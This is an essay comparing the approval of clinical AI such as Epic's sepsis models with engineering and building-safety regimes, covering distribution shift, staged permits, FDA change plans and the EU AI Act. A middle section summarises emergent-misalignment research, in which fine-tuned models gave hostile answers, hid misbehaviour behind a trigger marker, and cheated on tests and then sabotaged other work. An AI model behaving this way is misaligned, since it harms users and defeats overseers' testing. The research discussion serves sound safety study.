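Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. It can make a model less accurate by removing an accidental cue the model relied on. Even a model that relies only on sensible cues can become less accurate because the new patients differ from those in the earlier data.

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled the external tests of Epic's first sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those tests, the AUROC ranged across nine hospitals from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72, which is moderately useful. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that this version had static coefficients, so all nine hospitals were using the same formula.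 The model did worst at the two hospitals with the most sepsis, where about 12 per cent of patients had it. But the sepsis rate can't be the whole explanation, because the AUROC was 0.70 at a hospital with a rate of 8 per cent and only 0.60 at one with a rate of 6.5 per cent.

An approver cannot safely guess whether a model will do better or worse in a different kind of hospital either. Epic's children's model missed more cases in smaller community hospitals. The second adult model did better at the two health systems that included community or safety-net hospitals than at the two large academic centres. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict in patients who arrive with it than in those who develop it during a long and complicated stay.

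The score at which the alarm had to sound to catch 60 per cent of cases also varied: it was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases. The alarm can also cause a shift, because doctors who act on alerts may order cultures and antibiotics at different times, which changes the records the model uses.

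### No law that links strength to load

Structures also meet conditions their designers didn't expect, but engineers can rely on physics. Load and strength have the same unit, and a connection that holds 40 tons will hold 20, so an engineer can test at a high load and trust the result at lower ones. Medical cases have no comparable scale of difficulty, so a model may recognise sepsis after a rare infection and still miss an ordinary case in someone whose medication hides the fever.

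Varshney proposes a counterpart to the safety margin. Let θ stand for whatever the designer doesn't know about the conditions of use, such as the mix of patients. R(h, θ) is the expected error of model h under those conditions (R meant strength in the engineers' formula, but here it means risk). R*(θ) is the expected error of the best model anyone could have built by knowing θ in advance. The designer then looks for the model that minimises the largest gap:

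max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

Suppose a hospital group considers three possible mixes of patients. Its model would be wrong about 8, 12 and 20 per cent of patients in the three mixes, and the best possible model for each mix would be wrong about 6, 10 and 10 per cent. The gaps are 2, 2 and 10 percentage points, so the designer should work on the third mix, even if it is the least likely.

This is a sensible way to design a model, but it protects differently from a structural safety margin. Engineers want that margin to be large, while Varshney's gap is a shortfall that designers want to keep small. A large margin also helps against dangers nobody foresaw, because the same steel carries the extra load whatever its source, whereas Varshney's calculation covers only the conditions somebody thought to include.

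A model's own confidence is not a reliable sign that its answer is right. Developers often measure confidence by how far a case lies from the boundary between, say, "sepsis" and "no sepsis". Varshney notes that this distance means little where the training data contained few or no similar cases. The model can give a wrong answer with very high confidence for a patient with a rare combination of symptoms, so he would always send such patients to a human.

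### Identical copies that fail together

A common-cause failure is one fault that makes several copies or safeguards fail together. Wong and colleagues report company figures showing that 731 hospitals were using Epic's second sepsis model by August 2025. If one builder had put up 731 hospitals from the same drawings, they would all share any mistake in the drawings, but they would be unlikely to fail in the same week because they would stand on different ground and carry different loads. A software update can reach every hospital overnight. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, in which a faulty update to security software disabled Windows computers around the world.

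To miss fewer cases of sepsis, a hospital might run two different models and respond if either raises an alert. Suppose each model misses 10 per cent of cases. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same case only 1 per cent of the time. But if half of each model's misses are patients with such unusual symptoms that every model misses them, and the other misses are independent, both models miss about 5.3 per cent of cases. Models from different developers are likely to share such blind spots if they are trained on similar records. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that a second, independently developed system improves reliability, but they say it is very difficult to work out by how much.

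Local tuning makes the copies less alike, so they are less likely to fail together. But each hospital then has its own version, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the system will work well at the next.

### Small changes with wide effects

When the Hyatt's steel fabricator split the walkway rods in two, the load on the upper connections doubled. An engineer could have found this in a few minutes by drawing the forces. A developer who changes a learned system has no comparable calculation to predict the effects, because the system uses the same internal numbers for many different tasks.

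Training a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, on one narrow task can make it behave harmfully on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned finished models, meaning that they trained them further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for help with a program and received code with a security hole and no warning about it. The researchers then asked the models questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

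Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had openly requested for a computer security class. So insecure code alone was not enough, and the apparent dishonesty seems to have mattered. In another experiment, the training data included insecure code only when the request contained a particular marker. The resulting model behaved badly only when the marker was present, so a tester who didn't know about the marker would have found almost nothing wrong.

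Later work suggests that this effect extends beyond one dataset. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, even in quite small models. At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it on tests where cheating worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage other work. But researchers at OpenAI found that they could largely reverse the effect with a few hundred good examples and detect it from patterns of activity inside the model.

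All of these experiments used bad examples or rewarded bad behaviour, so an ordinary update might have no such side effects. They also involved language models, whereas a sepsis model that only produces a score cannot start giving hostile advice. Still, they give reason to doubt that testing only the changed task is enough after a narrow update.

### Failures that leave no visible damage

A weak structure sometimes gives a warning, such as a crack, a sagging floor or the bending beam that a worker reportedly noticed at the Hyatt. A wrong score from a model looks just like a right one. If the alarm stays silent and a patient dies of sepsis, the death looks to staff like those they would see now and then anyway. To find the failure, someone has to collect outcomes for many patients, including those who never triggered an alert, and compare them with the scores.

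Even then, some failures stay hidden. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so sepsis that nobody treated does not count as a missed case. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. The researchers looked for signs of this and found that the sepsis rate at each site had not changed after the new model arrived, which is reassuring but not conclusive. They also had to leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the headline accuracy does not show that the alarm could not help them.

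### How far the contrast holds

Buildings and aircraft, like AI systems, can fail because of systematic faults. The Hyatt walkways fell because all six upper connections had the same fault, which a fresh batch of steel would not have fixed. The apartment building whose columns were too small throughout also had a systematic fault. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to build what the engineers specified. The accidents came from the requirements themselves, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where nobody had dealt properly with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Complete specifications are hard to write in any field, and even a precise one can be wrong.

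Learned systems are also easier to investigate in some ways. The investigators at the National Bureau of Standards had to build copies of the walkway connections and break them. Someone investigating a sepsis model can copy it exactly at almost no cost, rerun it on the patient's data, and change one value at a time to see what would have set off the alarm. This works only if the operator has kept the data and the exact version of the model, and it can't show what the night doctor would have done with a warning.

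Learned systems also have the advantage that evaluators can compare two of them in bulk on real uses before choosing one, which structural engineers cannot do with two designs. While the second Epic model was sending alerts to the wards, the first ran silently on the same patients, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two directly across more than 200,000 real uses.

Repairs can also be quick in principle. Engineers have to strengthen a weak connection separately in each building that has it, whereas a developer can correct a model once and send the new version everywhere. In practice, more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025, nearly three years after the second came out. An update that reaches everyone at once can also spread a new fault just as widely.

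### Does established safety engineering transfer to AI?

Varshney thinks much of it does. He looks for machine learning versions of four engineering strategies. Engineers can remove a hazard, for example by filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen, and a model's designers can remove inputs that invite accidental cues. Engineers also build in reserves of strength, and he offers the worst-case calculation above as the equivalent. They use fuses and safety valves so that a failure does no harm, and a model can decline to answer and pass the case to a person. They also rely on procedures such as audits, training and warning notices, which can work for AI much as they do elsewhere. I think the reserves are the weakest match, for the reasons already given. Declining to answer is more promising, provided the trigger is better than the model's own confidence.

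Bloomfield and Rushby also want AI developers to use the traditional process, but they doubt that anyone can give strong assurance for the learned component. They think testing it from the outside gives very low confidence by the standards of critical systems. They would put a simpler and better-understood safeguard around it. The operators of a nuclear reactor, for example, don't need to model every detail of the core, because a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow can trigger a shutdown. They criticize the AI safety frameworks they examined for relying on adjusting the model instead, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

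A safeguard of this kind works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. That may be true of a robot arm that must stay inside a marked area, but it is less true of a sepsis warning, which nobody can check until the illness develops. A hospital could still have a nurse see every patient with dangerously low blood pressure, whatever the model's score, but this would catch the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones the hospital bought the model to find.

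The sharpest disagreement is about future systems. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that people worried about AI catastrophe had made "one of the dumbest mistakes" by rejecting safety practices from other fields. He later called for hundreds of pages of specifications, with behaviours and tolerances for each area of use. The forum post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is a reply from a physicist whose former colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. These engineers knew exactly what their device had to do and under what conditions. The sensor could work the first time because they understood it well enough to predict their test results in numbers.

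The physicist then imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's, that founds and runs a company. Nobody could specify what it should do on a given day, because its value would lie in thinking of things nobody else had. A list of prohibitions wouldn't be enough either, since a capable system could look for loopholes in the wording. The physicist still considers the engineers' methods the bare minimum, because such an AI would have to behave well the first time it had real power, but concludes that nobody yet knows how to apply them.

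One reader broadly agreed but thought the argument might seem counterintuitive, because AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots. Another was less convinced and proposed aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, much as car makers improve a vehicle without solving every problem that traffic causes. The physicist answered that a car can be 99.99 per cent reliable on a dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain, and that predicting this failure from the track results would require a deep understanding of the car.

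Part of this dispute comes from people discussing different kinds of system. A sepsis alarm has one job in a known setting, and Achiam's approach suits it fairly well, since a hospital can write down what it wants and measure whether it gets it. The argument about the company-running AI has little force there. But the point about the indoor track applies to both kinds of system. Epic's first model is a good example, since its accuracy fell outside the developer's test sites. Khlaaf's position seems the most useful for systems in use today. She would drop the methods that rely on the failure rates of parts, keep those that look for hazards in the whole system, and require the developer to define the conditions under which the system is meant to work. An approver can then refuse to extend approval beyond those conditions until there is evidence from outside them.

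| Difference | For approval | For tracing a cause |
|---|---|---|
| No complete specification | Agree on the outcome and the minimum requirements before testing | A harmful output may break no written rule |
| No law linking strength to load | Accept results only for conditions like those tested | Compare the case with similar ones, since no calculation gives the required capacity |
| Distribution shift | Test again at each new kind of site, and after changes in practice | Compare the people at the site with the training and test data |
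| Accidental cues | Ask which inputs the model uses and when they become available | Run the case again without the suspect input |
| Identical copies | Limit how many sites receive a new version at once | Look for the same failure at other sites |
| Small changes with wide effects | Treat an update as a new system, and test tasks that were not meant to change | Keep old versions and run the case on each |
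| No visible damage | Make the operator collect outcomes for everyone, including people who triggered no alert | Search the records for missed cases, because nobody may have reported them |

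## How approval is divided into stages

An approval covers a design as it stood on one day, and the design may change afterwards. The Hyatt Regency's engineers first drew the walkways with one set of rods, then accepted a switch to two, and nobody recalculated the load. Learned systems change more often than buildings, and even a narrow update can affect much of what they do. England, California, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EU all run approval schemes that deal in different ways with later changes.

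### The parts of a gate

At each gate, the approver decides one question, which should specify the system, version, use and place. "Is the sepsis alarm safe?" is too vague to give anyone a basis for refusal. The chief medical officer in the hypothetical hospital group could instead decide whether nurses on the teaching hospital's adult wards may receive alerts from version 3 of the model, at its current sensitivity, for the next six months.

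The approver should list the evidence required before seeing any of it. An enthusiastic approver who sees the results of the silent stage before deciding what counts as good enough can usually find a reason to go ahead. Besides accuracy figures, the list might include a rota showing who answers alerts at night. Who picks and pays the approver also matters, because an approver who depends on the applicant for future work has a reason to say yes.

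At each stage, an approver can approve the system, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as limiting its use to two hospital wards. Someone then has to check that the conditions are met. The scheme also needs a rule for when an approver hasn't answered yet. If silence counts as refusal, a slow approver can delay deployment, but counting it as approval means that systems can pass without review when an approver is overworked.

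Permission can last until a set date, until an event such as a new version, or indefinitely. Someone must be able to withdraw it at any point, and AI law is weakest on this. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explained when it may start again. Perez also had two language models classify a large set of incidents in which AI did harm. They found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis. Classification by language model is a rough method, but the figure would have to be badly wrong to overturn the conclusion that most of these systems were not stopped.

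Perez opens with a case from June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter that blocked a known way around the safeguards. The reopening sensibly relied on stages and evidence, but the government and Anthropic had to work out the process as they went.

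### England's gateways for higher-risk buildings

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. It spread through combustible cladding that contractors had fitted during a recent refurbishment. The refurbishment had needed building control approval, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* concluded that the approval process should have revealed any errors in the design or choice of materials before work began. It did not, and the inquiry found that many of the organisations involved had made errors.

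The inquiry also examined why approval had failed. Many clients, contractors and architects treated building control mainly as a source of advice. Private inspectors wanted to win and keep clients, and council departments competed with them for the same work. The Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up on the inquiry's recommendation, points to a further conflict of interest at the council responsible for Grenfell, which led large public building projects and also ran the department that checked building work.

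The Building Safety Act 2022 created a national Building Safety Regulator and three gateways for new residential buildings that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. At gateway 1, the regulator advises the planning authority on whether the site and layout allow for fire safety. At gateway 2, before construction starts, the regulator checks whether the detailed design meets the building regulations. At gateway 3, it checks whether the finished building meets them, and nobody may move in until the regulator is satisfied. Major work on an existing tall block also has to go through gateways 2 and 3.

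The law specifies who must supply the evidence. The client commissions the work, the principal designer is in charge of the design, and the principal contractor is in charge of construction. Once people live in the building, an "accountable person", usually the owner or manager, takes over the duty to manage fire and structural risks. At gateway 2 the regulator wants drawings, an explanation of how the design meets each rule, proof that the firms are competent, and a plan for controlling changes.

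This list does not include a fire safety strategy. The inquiry recommended that every gateway 2 application include one produced by a registered fire engineer, and the previous government response claimed that applicants already had to supply a strategy. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) corrects this claim, explaining that much fire safety information is compulsory but a strategy document is not. The inquiry also wanted a senior manager at the principal designer to sign a statement that the firm had taken all reasonable steps to make the design safe, and a director or senior manager at the contractor to give a personal undertaking. The government accepted both proposals but was still considering how to carry them out in September 2026, so England still has no close equivalent of the seal that Jack Gillum put on the Hyatt drawings.

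A developer of a tall block cannot choose its approver, because the Building Safety Regulator decides every case. For most other buildings, the builder can still choose between the local council and about 80 private firms. The Panel would end that choice, which it considers incompatible with impartial decisions. It heard that the number of inspections sometimes depended on pressure from clients rather than on risk, and that some houses were inspected only once, at completion, when it was too late to find structural defects. The Panel says that building control should take reasonable steps to check compliance but cannot find every defect, and that the client, designer and contractor remain responsible for following the rules.

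The regulator can approve an application, approve it with requirements, or reject it. An approval lapses if work hasn't begun within three years, and the regulator can issue a stop notice if the work breaks the rules. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) records 403 decisions at gateway 2 in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026, of which 92 per cent were approvals.

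| Work at gateway 2 | Decisions | Approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tall buildings and conversions | 42 | 95% | 20 weeks |
| Repairs to unsafe existing buildings | 122 | 93% | 32 weeks |
| Internal refurbishment | 218 | 91% | 30 weeks |
| Health service buildings | 21 | 86% | 20 weeks |

This is a large improvement. Inside Housing's *BSR triples its rate of Gateway 2 decisions* reports an average wait of 36 weeks in July 2025. Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026) reports that the regulator's specialist unit raised its approval rate from 39 to 91 per cent in its first year. Applicants may have learned what the regulator wants, or staff may be helping them fix weak applications instead of rejecting them. The regulator might also have lowered its standard under political pressure. Approval rates alone can't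 show which explanation is right, and defects found later in approved buildings would be better evidence.

That evidence doesn't exist yet for new towers, because by November 2026 no new building that had passed gateway 2 had reached final assessment at gateway 3. In the same 12 weeks, the regulator made 42 gateway 3 decisions. It approved 31 applications, with a median time of 21 weeks, and sent back the other 11 for missing documents. Most earlier gateway 3 decisions concerned work inside existing blocks, according to Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator approves seven in 10 Gateway 3 applications*.

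### California's permits for automated vehicles

California divides approval of self-driving vehicles into stages based on how much the public depends on the software. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a trained driver at the wheel, a second for testing with nobody at the wheel, and a third for deployment, which lets a company offer the vehicle to the public. A robotaxi firm also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

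For the first permit, a company must train its test drivers, carry $5 million of insurance or equivalent cover, and report collisions. To remove the driver, it also needs a communication link with the vehicle and a plan that tells police and firefighters how to deal with the vehicle. For deployment, the company must describe the conditions in which the vehicle can drive itself (the operational design domain) and certify that it will not drive itself outside them. Most of the evidence comes from the company, and the DMV cannot run its own equivalent of a load test.

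The conditions on a permit can be narrow. In 2021 the DMV gave Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, a deployment permit for parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. The limits loosened over the next two years. On 10 August 2023 the Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise and its competitor Waymo charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

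On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle hit her and stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact, so the vehicle tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, on the grounds that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

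The second ground concerned a meeting the day after the crash. According to the DMV, Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and didn't tell the officials what the missing part contained. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging. An approver that gets nearly all its evidence from the developer can't do its job if the developer withholds the worst of it, so it makes sense for misrepresentation to be a separate ground for suspension.

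The suspension had no fixed length. The DMV told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement and did not suspend its permit for testing with a driver, so the company could in principle have started again from the first stage. Cruise never regained its driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The state has since added measures milder than suspension. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. They could not easily do this before, because a ticket needed a driver. The revised rules that the DMV published for comment in April 2025 let the department restrict a company's fleet size, area, speed or weather conditions without suspending its permit. They also open the scheme to heavy lorries and set a minimum test mileage for each stage.

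### The FDA's route for medical devices

The FDA usually reviews a device once, before it is sold. A hospital that buys the device can then introduce it one ward at a time, but the FDA doesn't supervise those stages. The FDA's requirements depend on the review route. Most AI devices go through a 510(k), which compares them with an existing device. Bayesian Health's sepsis alarm was cleared this way. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo review instead, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which requires evidence that they are safe and effective. Clearance doesn't expire, but the FDA can order a recall or, more rarely, withdraw its permission.

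Under the ordinary rules, a developer must return to the FDA before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. These rules suit a pacemaker, but a developer who wants to retrain a sepsis model each year would have to either apply each year or let the model become outdated. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the developer describes future changes along with the original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again.

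The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides such a plan into three parts. The developer describes each intended change, sets out a protocol for making and testing it, and assesses its benefits and risks. For the invented sepsis alarm, the plan might look like this:

- **The change.** The vendor will retrain the model once a year on recent records from adult patients. The inputs and the purpose stay the same.
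- **The protocol.** The vendor will keep the test records apart from the training records. The new version must catch at least 60 per cent of cases, with no more false alarms than the old one, and must do so separately in teaching and community hospitals.
- **The impact assessment.** Retraining might improve the average while making the model worse for a small group, so the vendor will test each group and tell hospitals what has changed.

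If the retrained model catches 66 per cent of cases in teaching hospitals and 55 per cent in community hospitals, it fails, even though its average may be higher than before. The vendor would then have to keep the old version, try again, or submit a new application. The FDA has in effect approved a rule for accepting new versions, so if the model passes in both types of hospital, the vendor can release it and keep the records for inspection.

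The plan can't change the device's intended use, so the vendor couldn't use it to extend the alarm to children. The changes must be specific enough for the FDA to judge in advance, which rules out a general promise to improve the model. Congress also blocked one route to gradual drift. If another developer seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a plan, the comparison must be with the version the FDA originally cleared, not one later changed under the plan.

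The developer still runs the tests itself, using measures it chose years earlier. If those measures count only missed cases and false alarms, the tests won't show that the new version raises its alerts three hours later than the old one. A careful team can probably list most of the things that matter for a model that produces one score. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier suggest that a system that writes free text can go wrong in far more ways, and I doubt a plan of this kind would protect patients nearly as well there.

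### EU conformity assessment

Conformity assessment is the EU procedure that checks a product against legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Under the AI Act, the first step is to work out whether the system is high-risk. Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, imagines a contractor that buys one AI platform with five functions for a bridge repair programme. The function that assigns workers to tasks using profiles of their behaviour is high-risk. An engineer would worry more about the function that rates the bridge's condition, but it is not high-risk because the Act's list of critical infrastructure does not include structures. Samsami concludes that companies should classify each function separately rather than the whole product.

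For a system that is high-risk in the Act's sense, Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the marking of exams | The developer |
| Listed biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, and otherwise a notified body |
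| Regulated products and their safety components, such as many medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the existing law for that product |

A notified body is a private organisation that an EU state has authorised to do this work. The developer normally chooses one and pays its fees.

The evidence required is similar whether the developer or a notified body assesses the system. The developer must document how the system works, what data was used, how risks are managed, how accurate the system is and how people can oversee it. A developer assessing its own system checks these documents and its quality controls against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. A notified body examines the documents and can ask for further tests, then grants or refuses a certificate. The certificate lasts at most four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products,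 after which the body must reassess the system. A developer's own declaration has no fixed end date. National authorities can order a developer to correct or recall any system, whoever assessed it.

A *substantial modification* invalidates the earlier assessment, and the developer must arrange a new one. The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the developer planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This exception works much like the FDA's plan, although in most listed uses no outsider reviews the planned changes. An operator who makes a substantial modification takes on the developer's legal duties, so a hospital group that repurposed its alarm could be responsible for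 the new assessment.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Product laws such as the one on medical devices apply in the meantime.

A system already on the market when the rules take effect is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Developers therefore have a reason to release early and then avoid large changes, including useful ones. A smaller rush of this kind occurred in England around the introduction of a levy on new housing on 1 October 2026. The Building Safety Regulator received 17 applications for higher-risk buildings in July, 64 in September and 6 in October.

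### What happens when the approved thing changes

| Scheme | Changes the developer can make without a new decision | Changes that need one first |
|---|---|---|
| England's gateways | Minor changes, if it records them; a middle group, if it tells the regulator beforehand | Major changes, such as to the structural design, the number of storeys or the fire protection |
| California's permits | Most software updates within the approved driving conditions | A new area, a higher speed or other wider conditions |
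| FDA | Changes inside an approved plan, and changes unlikely to have a significant effect on safety or effectiveness | A new use, and other significant changes |
| EU AI Act | Changes it planned in the original assessment, and changes that affect neither compliance nor purpose | Substantial modifications, though the developer itself often makes the new decision |

England has the most detailed rules. A construction firm that replaced one long rod with two short ones in a tall block today would be changing the structural design, so it would have to wait for the regulator's consent. The firm must also log every change, and the regulator compares the log with the finished building at gateway 3. The log is useful only if people fill it in properly. Onetrace's press release *Gateway Three applications being processed nearly 50% faster* lists poorly documented changes among the most common faults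 that official guidance identifies in gateway 3 applications. Onetrace sells record-keeping software, so it has an interest in saying this, but the list comes from the authority that handles the applications.

In all four schemes, whoever makes a change is also the first to judge how important it is, as Daniel Duncan was when a technician asked him about the Hyatt's rods. A developer retraining a model has less information than Duncan had, because it cannot calculate the effect beforehand and the size of the update is a poor predictor of that effect.

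Classifying changes to learned systems by their measured effects would be safer. The developer would run the new version through every test the old one had passed, and go back to the approver if any result moved by more than an agreed amount. The FDA's plans come closest to this. California's permits are furthest from it, because they depend heavily on where and when a vehicle drives. When the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian, it was on a street, at an hour and at a speed that its permit allowed. The fault was in how the car behaved after a collision, and an update could have altered this behaviour without changing any of the permit's conditions.

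These rules also apply only when someone changes the system. Distribution shift can make a model worse without any update, and only monitoring or a new approval decision after a fixed period will catch that.

### Delay

The most common objection to gates is that they are slow, and England offers good evidence of this. Approval for a new tower there now takes 20 weeks, well above the regulator's 12-week target. According to Inside Housing, a House of Lords committee said the waits had badly damaged the finances of high-rise housing. The committee also warned that delays to repair schemes had left residents in unsafe buildings for longer. This second problem is more serious because the gate was meant to protect residents from that danger.

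The regulator replies that applicants cause much of the delay. It says that well-prepared applications move around 50 per cent faster than poor ones, and that slow answers to its questions add time. It also blames old cases for the long average on repairs. Repair applications submitted in 2026 take 22 to 26 weeks, against 32 for all repairs. I find the reply only partly convincing. Even the newer repair cases take about half a year, and the large gains since 2025 came after the regulator reorganised its work, so the regulator must have caused a good part of the original delay.

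Approvers should treat repairs differently from expansions. If a developer finds that its sepsis model misses cases in patients on a common drug, those patients remain exposed to the fault while the fix is under review. The approver could let the hospital immediately return to an earlier approved version or switch off the faulty function, and require full evidence only before the corrected model goes live everywhere. But a developer can describe almost any update as a safety fix. Emergency approvals that expire quickly unless the developer supplies the full evidence would make that label less attractive.

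### Self-assessment

Critics of the EU scheme object that most developers of listed high-risk systems will approve their own products. A company that has spent two years on a recruitment tool and has customers waiting is unlikely to decide that the tool can't be sold. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, complains more generally that companies can put AI systems into hospitals and financial markets with little more than their own assurances. That is fair for much of the market outside hospitals, but too strong for hospitals themselves, where the FDA and European notified bodies review many AI devices.

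Defenders of self-assessment can argue that outside assessment of every CV-sorting tool would need far more qualified assessors than exist, and that a developer who signs a false declaration risks penalties. An authority can also examine the documents later, which is an advantage over having none. But later review works only if the authority carries it out and the harm comes to light, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that software was involved.

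Requiring every developer to use a notified body would not remove the conflict of interest either, because developers choose and pay these bodies. The Panel criticised a similar arrangement in English building control, where builders choose and pay the people who check them, because it pushes fees and inspections down. Giving the work to the state can create another conflict. The UK government rejected the Grenfell inquiry's recommendation that the new construction regulator certify building products itself, because the regulator would then be overseeing its own certificates. The Panel has a similar worry about the Building Safety Regulator, which decides on tall buildings and also supervises the building control system.

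The Panel proposes that an independent body allocate the checking work according to competence, capacity and risk. The builder would still pay, but it could no longer reward a lenient checker with its next project. The EU could copy this for notified bodies without hiring more assessors, which makes it more practical than either extreme.

### Approvals that expire

Another objection is that the approver examines a version that will soon be replaced. If a developer releases an update every month, a four-year certificate could cover 48 versions, only one of which the notified body has examined in full. Two possible remedies are approved change plans and expiry dates. California already limits its testing permits to two years, and EU certificates also expire, though their terms are long compared with how often software changes.

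Saparning proposes a certificate for each deployment, covering a particular model, its data, the actions it can take, the people supervising it, the means of shutting it down and the intended use. Assessors would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment (how well it does what people intend), effects on third parties, control and auditability. In safety-critical settings, the deployment would have to reach the threshold on every score, so good accuracy could not make up for a missing off switch. The outcome would be approval, approval with conditions, or denial. The certificate would expire on a set date, and the issuer could revoke it sooner after a serious incident or if the model's performance drifted. Hospitals and insurers could check its status online, much as a browser checks a website's security certificate.

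Granting permission for one system in one setting is a useful idea, whereas an FDA clearance covers a device in any hospital that buys it. The scoring is much less convincing. There is no agreed way to measure alignment on a scale of 100, and an exact threshold would hide the judgement behind each number. The formula also needs correcting. Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm but approves systems that score *above* the threshold, so, taken literally, a more dangerous system would pass more easily. Presumably a high score is meant to indicate low risk.

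Expiry dates also create work for the regulator. A regulator with 3,000 approved systems and two-year certificates would face about 1,500 renewals a year in addition to new applications. England's regulator makes roughly 1,700 gateway 2 decisions a year at its present pace, and it is still working through old cases. If renewals became a formality to keep the queue short, they would falsely reassure operators.

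An approver could reduce its workload by tying expiry to events as well as dates. The hospital group's permission might end after two years, or earlier if the vendor changed the model outside its plan, the alarm moved to a new kind of hospital, or the share of missed cases rose above an agreed limit. A system that had stayed the same and performed well could then have a short review. The group would also need to decide in advance what happens on the wards if the permission runs out before the approver finishes its review. Switching off a good alarm because of a backlog could lead to deaths, but letting it run until the review was finished would mean the expiry date was not enforced. A single extension of fixed length, open only to systems whose monitoring shows no problem, would avoid both outcomes.

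## How much evidence each stage can provide

Suppose the hypothetical hospital group runs its sepsis alarm on 10,000 patients and the alarm seriously harms none of them. The chief medical officer must then decide whether to extend it to the next 100,000. The clean record is good news, but a short calculation shows how much harm is still possible.

### The rule of three

The group first has to define failure. Here, it means serious harm to a patient that would not have happened without the alarm, for example because a nurse put off a check when the alarm didn't sound. A missed case of sepsis doesn't count as a failure by itself, because even a good alarm misses many cases.

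Let p be the probability of a failure for each patient, and suppose that patients are independent, so that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. One patient gets through without a failure with probability 1 − p, and n patients all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The group wants to know how high p could be before a clean pilot became a surprise. If a surprise means a chance of 5 per cent, the limit is the value of p for which

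(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

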